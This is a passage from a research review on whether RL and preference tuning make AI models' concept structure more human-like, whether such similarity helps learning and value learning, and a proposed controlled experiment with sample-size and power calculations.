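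Gao and colleagues disagree that instruction tuning brings models closer to the brain. Aw and colleagues found that some of the larger models improved little or not at all, and suggest that these models may already have been close to the noise ceiling. In two of the three datasets Aw and colleagues used, Feghhi and colleagues found that simple features, such as sentence length and position, explained much of a language model's score. The 6.2% gain is small enough to need checking against those features.

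*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) likewise reports that models were more similar to brain activity after training on human preferences and values, and argues that this training mattered more than model size. However, it compares pretrained models with finished chat models, so it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT that usually comes before it.

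Only one of the models that Aw and colleagues tested, StableVicuna-13B, was trained with RLHF. The action-tuned models in the video game study were trained with SFT and DPO. This leaves very little evidence about how RL itself affects a language model's match with the brain.

### Answers in psychology experiments

The clearest evidence that RLHF makes models more human-like comes from tests of language. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. The tasks tested subject–verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version gave significantly more human-like answers, and its errors were also more like those people make.

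This is evidence about RL itself, but it covers one old model and doesn't test which concepts are alike. The answers could also have improved because the RLHF version was better at following the instructions.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with far more data. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses, and measured the probability *p* that each model gave to each response. The score is the average of −log *p*, so a lower score means a better match.

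Base models predicted people better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These differences are small, but they appeared in all three model families and were larger in newer models. The gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The largest gaps were in experiments on reasoning and language, which include some judgments of how similar words are.

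The format of the tests may explain much of the conflict with Studdiford and colleagues. Binz and colleagues gave the model each participant's whole session, including earlier answers, so a base model could continue the pattern without having to follow an instruction. In the triplet test, each question stood alone, and the model had to follow the instruction. Base models did worse when they had to follow instructions and better when they didn't, as one would expect if tuning mainly improves how models answer questions.

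The transcripts may also favour base models, since predicting the next piece of text is what pretraining teaches. The paper doesn't separate the effects of SFT, DPO and RL. The effect of 0.14 is suggestive because developers typically use RL to train reasoning models, but these models have usually had other kinds of tuning too.

Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Centaur, which Binz and others had tuned on an earlier collection of these experiments, predicted people better than its base model, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data. The effect evidently depends on what the training rewards or has the model imitate.

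### Matching the average person and matching the spread

A model can become more like the average person while reflecting less of how people differ. Suppose 60% of people say that *meow* is closer to *cat* than to *rat*, and 40% say the opposite. A model that gave these answers probabilities of 60% and 40% before tuning might give them 95% and 5% afterwards.

A test that compares the model's usual answer with the majority's would score the tuned model higher, because it chooses *meow* more consistently. On the measure that Binz and colleagues used, where a higher number means a worse match, it would do much worse:

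before: −(0.6 ln 0.60 + 0.4 ln 0.40) = 0.67

after: −(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) = 1.23

The tuned model does worse here because it treats a common human answer as very unlikely. Binz and colleagues found that such overconfidence could not explain their whole result, because the tuned models were also less accurate when only each model's most probable answer was counted.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested the spread of views more directly. They asked models questions about ten animals and ten American politicians, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. To simulate different people, they described individuals with various ages, jobs and home towns to the models, or raised the temperature to make the answers more random.

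Earlier research put the probability that a group of real people holds more than one concept of a word at 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. For groups simulated by language models, the estimated probability was well below these figures for most models. It was about eight percentage points lower for models trained on preferences than for comparable models without this training.

The simulated people still disagreed with one another, often at least as much as real people do. But real people's answers fell into groups, as if some shared one view of a politician and others shared another. The models' disagreements were closer to random noise, so raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem.

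In a second test, each simulated person chose a colour for a word such as *chalk* twice, which let the researchers compare the variation within each person's answers to the variation between people. Preference training again reduced diversity overall, except in the Gemma models at higher temperatures.

These results mostly concern DPO, because three of the five pairs of models differed in DPO and only two differed in RL. One of those two pairs compared Llama 2 with its RLHF version, but the original Llama 2 gave too many invalid answers to be included. The remaining pair compared Starling, a model trained by RL on preferences from another AI system, with a model that had already been through a round of RL. It therefore doesn't show the full effect of RL on diversity.

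In the GPT-3 study, Contreras Kallens and colleagues found that the RLHF version's uncertainty was closely related to how much people differed in their answers, which is some evidence that RLHF can preserve information about human disagreement. But a model could be less certain on the questions that divide people and still be too certain on every question. In the *cat* example, it might give *rat* a probability of 5% when 40% of people choose it, and 1% when 10% do.

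## Whether human-likeness scores predict anything useful

A psychologist may want a system with human-like concepts simply as a model of people. Someone who builds or relies on an AI system needs another reason to care, such as evidence that the system learns faster, makes fewer strange mistakes or more easily learns what people want. Most of the evidence comes from vision models, and much of it is correlational.

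### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths start from a communication game. Alice sees a new object and tells Bob where it belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to *a* than to *b*?" Bob interprets her answers using his own representation. If they disagree on a share ε of such questions, the usable information in each answer, in bits, is:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

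The number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/C. If they disagree on 10% of questions, he needs about 1.9 times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement. At 40% he needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% he learns nothing from the answers. Above 50%, learning gets easier again, because Bob can reverse the answers if he knows that most of them are wrong for him. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between agreement and learning, with the worst learning at medium agreement.

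One study tested whether human-likeness predicts few-shot learning, which means learning new categories from a small number of labelled examples (here between one and 80 per category). It compared similarities from 491 vision models trained on ImageNet with about 425,000 judgments from 1,200 people. The five most human-like models learned far better than the rest. The five least human-like came second, ahead of five models with average scores.

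The same order appeared when the models had to classify unusual images. The table groups the models by triplet agreement with people.

| Test images | Five most human-like | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural photographs that fool most classifiers | 44.6% | 18.4% | 30.0% |
| paintings, toys and other renditions | 54.3% | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| black-and-white sketches | 40.3% | 29.9% | 37.0% |

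The relationship is weaker across all 491 models than it looks in the groups of five. After accounting for ImageNet accuracy, the correlations between accuracy on these images and how far a model's human-likeness was from the average, in either direction, were between 0.11 and 0.24. The relationship with few-shot learning was stronger, explaining about 20% of the variance when models had one example per category. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people judged.

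The results for the least human-like models don't clearly support the theory, which predicts that models learn worst at 50% agreement with people. The test instead measured distance from the models' average score. A vision model that disagreed with people on most questions would be very odd, so the lowest-scoring models were probably close to 50%, where they should have learned worst. A simpler explanation is that a few good but unusual models may account for much of the upturn at low scores, since all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low human-likeness and learned well from few examples. A low score doesn't show that a model learns badly, but there is little reason to think it helps.

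Later findings are also mixed. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) found that vision models that match the brain better tend to generalise better. But Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, found that matching brains and behaviour was only weakly linked to resisting deliberate attacks, which make tiny changes to an image so that a model misclassifies it. They scored 118 models on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library that compares vision models with brain recordings and human behaviour and also includes engineering tests. The average match with brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variance in accuracy under attack. The average match with behaviour explained 7%, and only for the weakest attack.

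This doesn't contradict Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who used natural photographs rather than computed attacks, but it does mean that the claim "human-like models are more robust" is too broad. Some individual tests predicted resistance to attacks well, particularly those that measured responses to texture or whether a model relies on shape or texture. So a specific similarity to people may be a more useful predictor than a high average score.

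### Making a model more human-like on purpose

In all these comparisons, better training could have improved both human-likeness and performance. The Levels study provides stronger evidence because Muttenthaler and colleagues changed how human-like the models were and then retested them.

They did this with the training described earlier, in which models imitate a teacher model fitted to human judgments. The teacher judged ten million triplets, each with two images from one broad cluster and one from another, and a penalty discouraged the other models from moving far from their original weights. After this training, the researchers tested the models on ordinary machine learning tasks:

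- With one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were substantial, such as a 2.7-fold increase for one model on pictures of pets.
- Accuracy improved on all four benchmarks in which the test images show different subtypes of a category from the training images.
- On the natural photographs that fool most classifiers, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

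One plausible reason is that the training rearranged broad categories. For example, the classifier that had placed lizards near plants placed them closer to other animals after the training, so a single picture of a lizard became a better example of an animal.

The gains may not come entirely from the human judgments, because the models also copied a strong teacher. The researchers checked this for human-likeness by repeating the procedure with a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgments. The classifier ViT-B matched people on 34.9% of THINGS triplets originally, 47.5% after copying the unfitted teacher and 60.5% after copying the fitted one, so about half of the gain came from what the teacher had learned before it was fitted. The improvements in the list compare each model with its original version, so some of them could also come from copying the teacher. The tests also use categories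 that people defined, which favours a model that groups things as people do.

The effect on human-likeness is well supported. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compared nine of the trained models with their original versions and found that triplet accuracy rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The trained models also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex better, with the average correlation rising from 0.352 to 0.404.

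The benefits are less consistent for multimodal models. E and colleagues trained three Qwen3-VL models on human odd-one-out choices. Afterward, the models' scores rose by 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points on MMMU, a test of multimodal reasoning and knowledge, but fell by up to 3.6 points on MMBench, another general test. Neither change is clearly due to the human choices, because the training data also contained 228,000 examples of other tasks, such as captioning images.

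Shared representations can also help people learn from machines. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), 480 people learned categories from machine teachers. Students did about as well with a teacher that was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8 with them as with one that made no errors but had an alignment of 0.3. The pattern was less clear when the categories were laid out in columns, apparently because people didn't expect that arrangement.

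### Learning what people value

Human-like concepts might also help a system learn human values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* with a multi-armed bandit, a simple RL task in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a set of options and receives a reward. The agent's choices don't change its situation, so it doesn't need to plan ahead.

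The options were 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100. The agent's reward for choosing an action was the average rating plus a little random noise. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose from ten randomly selected actions. The researchers counted a choice as bad if the action's average rating was below 50.

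The agent couldn't read the descriptions. It had a fixed table of similarities between actions and used it to predict the rewards of actions it hadn't tried. In one version of the method, the predictions are:

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*

Here *y* is the list of rewards so far, *K* contains the similarities among the actions already tried, and *K*\* contains their similarities to the new actions.

Suppose an agent has scored −40 for stealing the quarter and +10 for buying the coffee, measured from the middle of the scale, and that these two actions have a similarity of zero. It is now considering refusing to pay a taxi driver. If its table gives this action a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.1 to the coffee, it predicts a score of −31 and avoids it. A table based on shared words might swap the two similarities, because both the taxi and the coffee involve paying. The prediction would then be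 +4, and the agent might try it. (These numbers are invented.)

The researchers took 20 similarity tables from language models, using either embedding distances or prompted ratings, and compared them with similarity judgments from 200 people. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each agent learned from 25 of the 50 actions and then chose among the other 25 without further learning. The table below shows how the agents' results for morality correlated with the human-likeness of their similarities.

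| | While learning | With new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Number of bad choices | 0.14 | −0.69 |

The results for new actions fit the idea that human-like similarities help an agent generalise. But while learning, agents with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices. The same was true for compassion, integrity and loyalty, three of the nine other qualities the researchers tested. They explain that these agents chose more actions rated just below 50 and far fewer that people considered very bad. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the claim of safer learning depends on how bad the choices were rather than how many there were.

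The statistical evidence is also weaker than the published p-values suggest. A correlation of 0.36 would not be significant if each of the 20 tables counted as one observation. The reported p-values below 0.0001 are possible only if the analysis counted repeated runs with the same table as separate observations.

Two further experiments provide better support. In the first, the researchers gradually changed each language model's table towards the human one, and every model's performance improved. In the second, agents given a table based only on the length of each description made 594 bad choices in 1,000 steps while learning morality, compared with 38 for agents with the human table. When the reward was the length of the description, agents with the length table did better during learning. Human-like similarities therefore help agents learn what people care about, but they don't help agents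 learn everything.

An earlier simulation by Wynn and colleagues is less informative. They gave each imaginary action a morality score *m* between −3 and 3, which the agent had to learn, and defined the similarity of two actions as 6 − |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ|. A perfectly "human-like" similarity table therefore already contained information about the scores, so it was bound to help the agent learn them.

The researchers also had nine language models play the game directly, by reading the options and previous rewards. Their human-likeness scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice, so the game was too easy to show much difference between them.

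It is hard to know how far these results apply to an agent in a richer environment. The bandit agent received an honest human rating after every choice, and its similarities never changed. An agent that learns a game from reward changes its representations as it learns, so it might lose human-like similarities it started with. The ratings also came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging them hides disagreements about what is right.

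### Having a concept and acting on it

The bandit also shows why human-like concepts don't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the reward were reversed, so that the agent earned most for the actions people considered worst. Every score in *y* and every prediction would change sign, but the similarity table would stay the same. The agent would learn to seek out cruel actions as efficiently as the original agent learned to avoid them. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their approach to teach an agent harmful values.

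A system can therefore have a human concept of harm without any tendency to avoid harm, just as a good swindler needs to understand trust in order to exploit it. Agreement about objects implies even less about agreement on values, since two people can sort animals in exactly the same way and disagree about whether to eat them.

Language models can also fail to use information they have. Some LRMs in the video game study described a shorter route and then repeated the longer one. No study appears to have tested directly whether models with more human-like concept structure are more likely to act on their concepts.

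Whether a similarity score has to predict behaviour to be useful for alignment depends partly on what "aligned" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common view, on which a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour is what its users or developers want. A similarity score then matters only if it helps predict behaviour. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues instead that value alignment rests on compatible representations, because people can't judge an output that they can't interpret. Even if this is right, compatible representations would be necessary for shared values but not sufficient.

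### Is human-likeness a good goal?

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) defends pursuing human-like AI partly on the grounds that people can more easily understand and predict a system that reasons and behaves as they do. Such systems could also simulate people better. These are good reasons, but they mostly concern behaviour, and the paper accepts that behaviour can be human-like without human-like representations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue more directly for human-like representations, calling their similarity to human ones a measurable way to make progress on AI alignment in general.

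Hoak and colleagues criticize one promised benefit of matching people, security against attacks, but not the goal itself. Some of the most important objections to the goal come from its supporters. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that matching people could reproduce or amplify their social biases. They also note that human representations may be unhelpful in fields such as protein folding and drug design, where a model should instead match the laws that govern the system.

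A model trained to match an alchemist's judgments would have scored well on human-likeness but learned incorrect chemistry. Conversely, some of AlphaZero's chess concepts were unfamiliar but appeared to help grandmasters solve puzzles. A low score can mean that a model has missed a distinction people make or found a useful one they haven't, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

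## How to run a fair comparison

A language model and a game-playing agent differ in objective, data, architecture and prior knowledge all at once, so two human-likeness scores can't explain why one is higher. A fair comparison would change one of these at a time:

- **Objective:** do networks with the same experience organise it differently when one learns to earn reward and another learns to predict?
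- **Data:** does the same network become more human-like when it learns from different games or images?
- **Architecture:** does a transformer learn a different concept structure from a convolutional network trained in the same way?
- **Prior knowledge:** how much of a language model's score comes from what it learned before it encountered the game?

Nobody appears to have done this using human similarity judgments. The following design is a proposal that combines parts of earlier studies.

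### A precedent in vision

Raugel and colleagues showed that changing one factor at a time is practical. They trained eight versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch, varying the model's size, the length of training and the type of training images.

One study compared types of image by training three copies of a 300-million-parameter model on ten million images each. One copy learned from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three predicted brain activity better after training, but the copy trained on photographs did best, even in the early visual area V1. The copies had the same architecture and number of training steps, so the type of image is a convincing explanation for the difference.

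Model size had a smaller effect than training. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation with brain activity from 0.096 to 0.107, whereas training tripled the 7-billion-parameter version's score, to 0.09. The paper concludes that the largest models match the brain best, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored lower than the smallest model, so these averages may not be directly comparable.

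The 7-billion-parameter model reached half of its final score in about the first 2% of training. Its predictions took longer to improve for prefrontal areas than for early visual ones. Researchers who compare a briefly trained network with a fully trained one could therefore mistake an effect of training length for an effect of the objective. Another reason to save copies throughout training is that, in Halvagal and colleagues' maze, the similarity patterns typical of DQN and PPO appeared before the agents reached their best performance.

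Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and did not vary the objective. They also appear to have trained each version once, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) is a closer precedent for changing the training objective. It compared language models trained on the same text, some with an added objective that emphasises concepts over exact words. Averaged over three training runs, the models with the added objective matched human ratings of sentence similarity better than all the alternatives. Neither study included an RL agent.

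### Training several networks on one agent's experience

The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate in reinforcement learning because an agent's choices affect the data it learns from. The earlier Super Mario Bros. experiment used the same architecture for several objectives, but the network trained on reward learned from its own games, while the networks trained by imitation learned from human games.

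*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) introduced a way to train two agents on the same data. An active agent plays and learns as usual. A passive agent with the same architecture learns from the same batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order, but doesn't influence the games. The paper suggests using this method to study how a learning algorithm affects representations.

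A comparison of concept structure could extend the method to other objectives:

| Network | Experience | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | its own games | earn reward |
| Passive reward copy | the reward agent's recorded games | earn reward |
| Imitation copy | the same recorded games | choose the reward agent's actions |
| Prediction copy | the same recorded games | predict the next image |
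| Untrained copy | none | nothing |

The passive reward copy is necessary because the reward agent differs from the imitation copy in both its objective and its control over its own experience. Comparing the three copies that learn from recordings isolates the effect of the objective, while comparing the reward agent with the passive reward copy tests the effect of that control.

The imitation copy needs good examples, but the reward agent's early moves are almost random. Researchers could run the fully trained reward agent on all the recorded images and train the copy to predict the action the agent would choose for each one. This copy would still train on the same images as the others.

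All five networks should have the same main layers and differ only in their output layers. The prediction copy needs a larger output section to produce an image, so researchers should compare only the main layers.

### Passive agents often fail to learn

Passive agents usually play badly, which is a problem for this method. Ostrovski and colleagues tested 57 Atari games and found that the active and passive networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average after 100 million steps. In another test, the passive agent started with an exact copy of a trained agent's weights and learned from the games the trained agent went on to play. The passive agent's performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

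The researchers attribute this to the recordings having too few examples of actions the active agent rarely takes. The passive network may overestimate the value of such an action, and it doesn't correct the mistake because it never tries the action in the training games.

A difference between the passive reward copy and the imitation copy could therefore arise simply because one of them failed to learn the game. To check this, researchers could train another passive copy half on recorded games and half on games it plays itself. In tests by Ostrovski and colleagues, this mixture closed the performance gap completely, and even 10% to 20% of the agent's own experience reduced it substantially. The mixed copy's training data no longer exactly matches that of the other copies, but if its concept structure resembles that of the fully passive copy, poor play is unlikely to explain the difference.

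Recording an active agent that makes more random moves also helps, although too many random moves would harm the agent's performance. In simple control tasks, wider networks had a smaller gap too.

DQN learns from stored experience, so it suits the passive copy better than PPO does. Researchers should still train a PPO agent on the same game, since Halvagal and colleagues found that DQN and PPO merge different situations.

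Researchers can then use the same set of networks to answer the questions about architecture and data. They could repeat the training with a small transformer, or keep the architecture and train on recordings of human play or on a different game.

### Adding the language models

The comparison also needs a pretrained language model that receives a text description of each scene. It needs a copy of that model trained further by RL in the same game, to show the effect of reward.

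Comparing either model with the reward agent wouldn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge, because they also differ in size, architecture and input. A cleaner test would be to train the language model's architecture from random weights in the game, using the same RL method. This would take a huge amount of computation for a model with billions of parameters, and the model might never learn to read the descriptions from reward alone. Researchers would probably have to use a small language model and short, regular descriptions.

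Names in the descriptions give the language model information that the agent lacks. Researchers could therefore write two versions of the descriptions, one that uses ordinary names and another that uses codes such as "object 17" and describes each object's shape, pattern and movement. The difference between the model's scores on the two versions would show how much it relies on names.

### Two sets of items

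A fair comparison should test both everyday objects and objects invented for the game, and report the scores separately. An agent trained on one game has never encountered most everyday objects, and a language model that has not played the game has no way to know what the invented ones do. Testing only one kind of object could therefore determine which system scores higher.

The 128 concepts that Studdiford and colleagues used would be a convenient everyday set. The game set has to be made for the study, and its objects must vary independently in appearance, in kind and in what happens when the player touches them. If every animal were striped and dangerous, nobody could tell which of these properties a network was using.

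Sixty objects are enough to include every combination of four surface patterns, five kinds and three consequences:

- **look:** plain, striped, spotted or checked
- **kind:** animal, vehicle, plant, tool or food
- **consequence:** earns points, costs points or has no effect

The kinds should also behave differently in the game. For instance, animals could wander while vehicles move in straight lines. Otherwise, a network trained only in the game could learn about kinds only from their shapes. These differences in behavior make the separation slightly imperfect, because how a dangerous object moves affects how the player should avoid it.

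Some triplets of these objects are especially informative. Take a striped frog that earns points, a spotted dog that costs points and a spotted truck that earns points. The frog and the dog share only their kind, the frog and the truck only their consequence, and the dog and the truck only their pattern. Each possible answer therefore points to a different property:

| Odd one out | Pair left together | Property they share |
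|---|---|---|
| truck | frog and dog | kind |
| dog | frog and truck | consequence |
| frog | dog and truck | look |

Of the 34,220 possible triplets, 1,440 (about 4%) are like this. A random sample of 3,540 would include only about 150 of them, so researchers should select them deliberately.

Particular objects could still bias the result. People may find frogs more similar to trucks than to dogs for reasons the researchers did not anticipate. To check whether such similarities affect the results, researchers could make several versions of the game that assign different consequences to the same objects.

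### Judgments from people who have played

Human judgments of game objects should come from people who have played the game, because others can't know what the objects do. After playing, each person could take a short quiz on what the objects do. Researchers would then know whether someone had ignored an object's effect when judging it or had never learned it.

A second group should judge the same pictures without playing. The difference between the groups would show how much experience of the game changes human concept structure. If that experience changes very little, a network that sorts everything by consequence is unlike people even after they have learned the game. The groups should be separate because people who judged the objects both before and after playing could be influenced by their first answers.

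The instructions should ask for the odd one out without mentioning look, kind or consequence. Researchers can then compare how often people and networks use each property, and whether they give the same answer to each triplet. Both measures are useful because two systems could each group by kind 60% of the time, but on different triplets.

Researchers can average each network's activations for an object over the same scenes, choose layers using separate items, and also score the language models' prompted answers.

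### How many judgments

The planning rule *n*·*d*·log₂(*n*) gives the number of judgments needed to fit a human map of the 60 game objects. If ten dimensions are enough, which a pilot study should check, the number is:

60 × 10 × log₂(60) ≈ 3,540

*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak) cites a minimum twice as high, 2*dn* log *n*. But this counts comparisons such as "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?", and each odd-one-out answer gives two of them. The 3,540 answers therefore provide 7,080 comparisons, which is almost exactly the minimum if the logarithm has base 2.

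That leaves no margin for error. The guarantees that Jain and colleagues prove also assume independent answers to randomly chosen triplets, and two comparisons from one answer are not independent. It would therefore be sensible to collect more than the minimum. The 1,440 selected triplets are not a random sample, so they should be used as a separate test and not to fit the map.

The study would need 24,900 answers, five for each of the 3,540 random triplets and 1,440 selected ones. At 330 answers per person, this would take 76 players and another 76 people who have not played.

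### How small a difference the study could detect

A study also needs enough data to distinguish one network's score from another's. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two independent scores near the same accuracy *p*, each based on *N* triplets, the difference that a test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power is approximately:

difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*]

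With 50% accuracy and 3,540 triplets, this gives 3.3 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a similar approximation and has a simulation for scores that are not independent.

When two networks answer the same triplets, their scores are not independent, because both tend to get the easy ones right. Comparing them triplet by triplet removes much of this shared variation, since only the triplets that one network gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in scores. If the networks' answers were independent and each was 50% accurate, they would differ in this way on half the triplets. If they differ on only a quarter, the detectable difference falls to 2.4 points. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also describes this advantage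 of paired comparisons.

Clustering has the opposite effect. Each object appears in about 177 of the 3,540 triplets, so one network's unusual representation of the frog can affect many answers. Suppose each object accounts for just 1% of the variation in the difference between two networks' results. The detectable difference would then be much larger:

| Design | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
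| 3,540 triplets, independent scores | 3.3 points |
| the same triplets for both networks | 2.4 points |
| the same triplets, with clustering by object | 5.9 points |
| all 34,220 triplets, with clustering by object | 5.5 points |
| 3,540 triplets from 120 objects, with clustering by object | 4.5 points |

Doubling the number of objects from 60 to 120 would help considerably, but a map of 120 objects would take about 8,300 judgments. Collecting nearly ten times as many triplets on the same 60 objects would hardly help. Researchers can ignore clustering by object if their claim concerns only these 60 objects.

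Answers also cluster by person. If eleven people provided all 3,540 answers, each person's habits would affect about 9% of the data. It is better to recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions.

The number of training runs could limit the comparison more than anything else. Each run starts from a different random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and other random choices. If scores from the same kind of network have a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison of two objectives could detect a difference as small as about 6.1 points with three seeds each, 4.0 with five and 2.7 with ten. Ten seeds for each objective would be feasible in a small game. Researchers can detect smaller differences by training one copy for each objective on every reward agent's recordings and comparing the copies trained on the same recordings.

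For the pretrained language model, running different seeds measures only the variation from RL in the game, because all the copies share the same pretraining. Using several language models from different developers would partly address this.

Researchers should resample training runs as well as objects and people. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses two further checks that would suit this study. The first is to compare two samples from the same model, where the method should find no difference. For networks trained in a game, researchers could compare two groups of seeds with the same objective. The second is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. Researchers who detect no effect of reward can then call the effect negligible only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin.

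Choosing a few main comparisons beforehand reduces the risk of false positives. The five game-trained or untrained networks in the table and the two main language models form 21 possible pairs. With four planned comparisons, Holm's correction (included in *evalci*) would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125.

### What the results could show

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
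| The three copies trained on recordings score about the same, and all beat the untrained copy | experience of the game matters more than the objective |
| The prediction copy groups objects by kind, while the passive reward copy groups them by consequence | the objective shapes concept structure |
| The reward agent is more human-like than the passive reward copy | controlling its own experience helped, or the passive copy failed to learn the game |
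| No trained copy beats the untrained one | the pictures and the architecture account for the match |
| The language model leads on everyday objects but not on game objects | its lead comes from knowledge of particular things |
| The language model's lead disappears when codes replace names | the names supplied much of the human concept structure |
| RL moves the language model's choices towards consequence | reward can reorganise concepts that a model learned from text |

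Grouping by consequence counts as unlike people only if the human players don't do it too.

Even if the language model's concepts are more human-like than the agent's on both sets of objects, the reason could be the model's broader experience. Testing this would require training an agent by reward in many environments, with objects and events as varied as those people encounter.

### A checklist for published comparisons

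Few studies will satisfy every point in this list. An uncontrolled difference in training or a missing untrained control can change the conclusion, but a missing noise ceiling mainly makes it hard to tell how good a score is.

1. **Which kind of human-likeness did the researchers measure?** Matching choices, distances and brain activity are different results.
2. **What else differs between the models?** Check their data, size, architecture and input as well as their objective.
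3. **Which RL algorithm did they use?** Also check whether the language model had already been through RL.
4. **Was every system familiar with the items?** A low score on unfamiliar objects says little about a model's concepts.
5. **Did people and models get the same information?** Names, photographs and written descriptions can each reveal something the others don't.
6. **How did the researchers choose the readout?** Look for results from other layers or prompts, and for a choice made on separate data.
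7. **How well did an untrained copy do?** It should have the same architecture and go through the same layer search and fitting.
8. **Could one broad distinction explain the score?** Look for results within categories, or for items that separate look from kind.
9. **How much do people agree with one another?** The noise ceiling should match the way the researchers scored the models.
10. **What do the error bars cover?** Error bars based only on the number of triplets leave out variation between objects, people and training runs.
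11. **Does a claim of "no difference" have a margin?** A large p-value from a small study isn't enough.
12. **Did the agent learn the task?** Game scores should accompany the similarity scores, especially for an agent trained on recordings.
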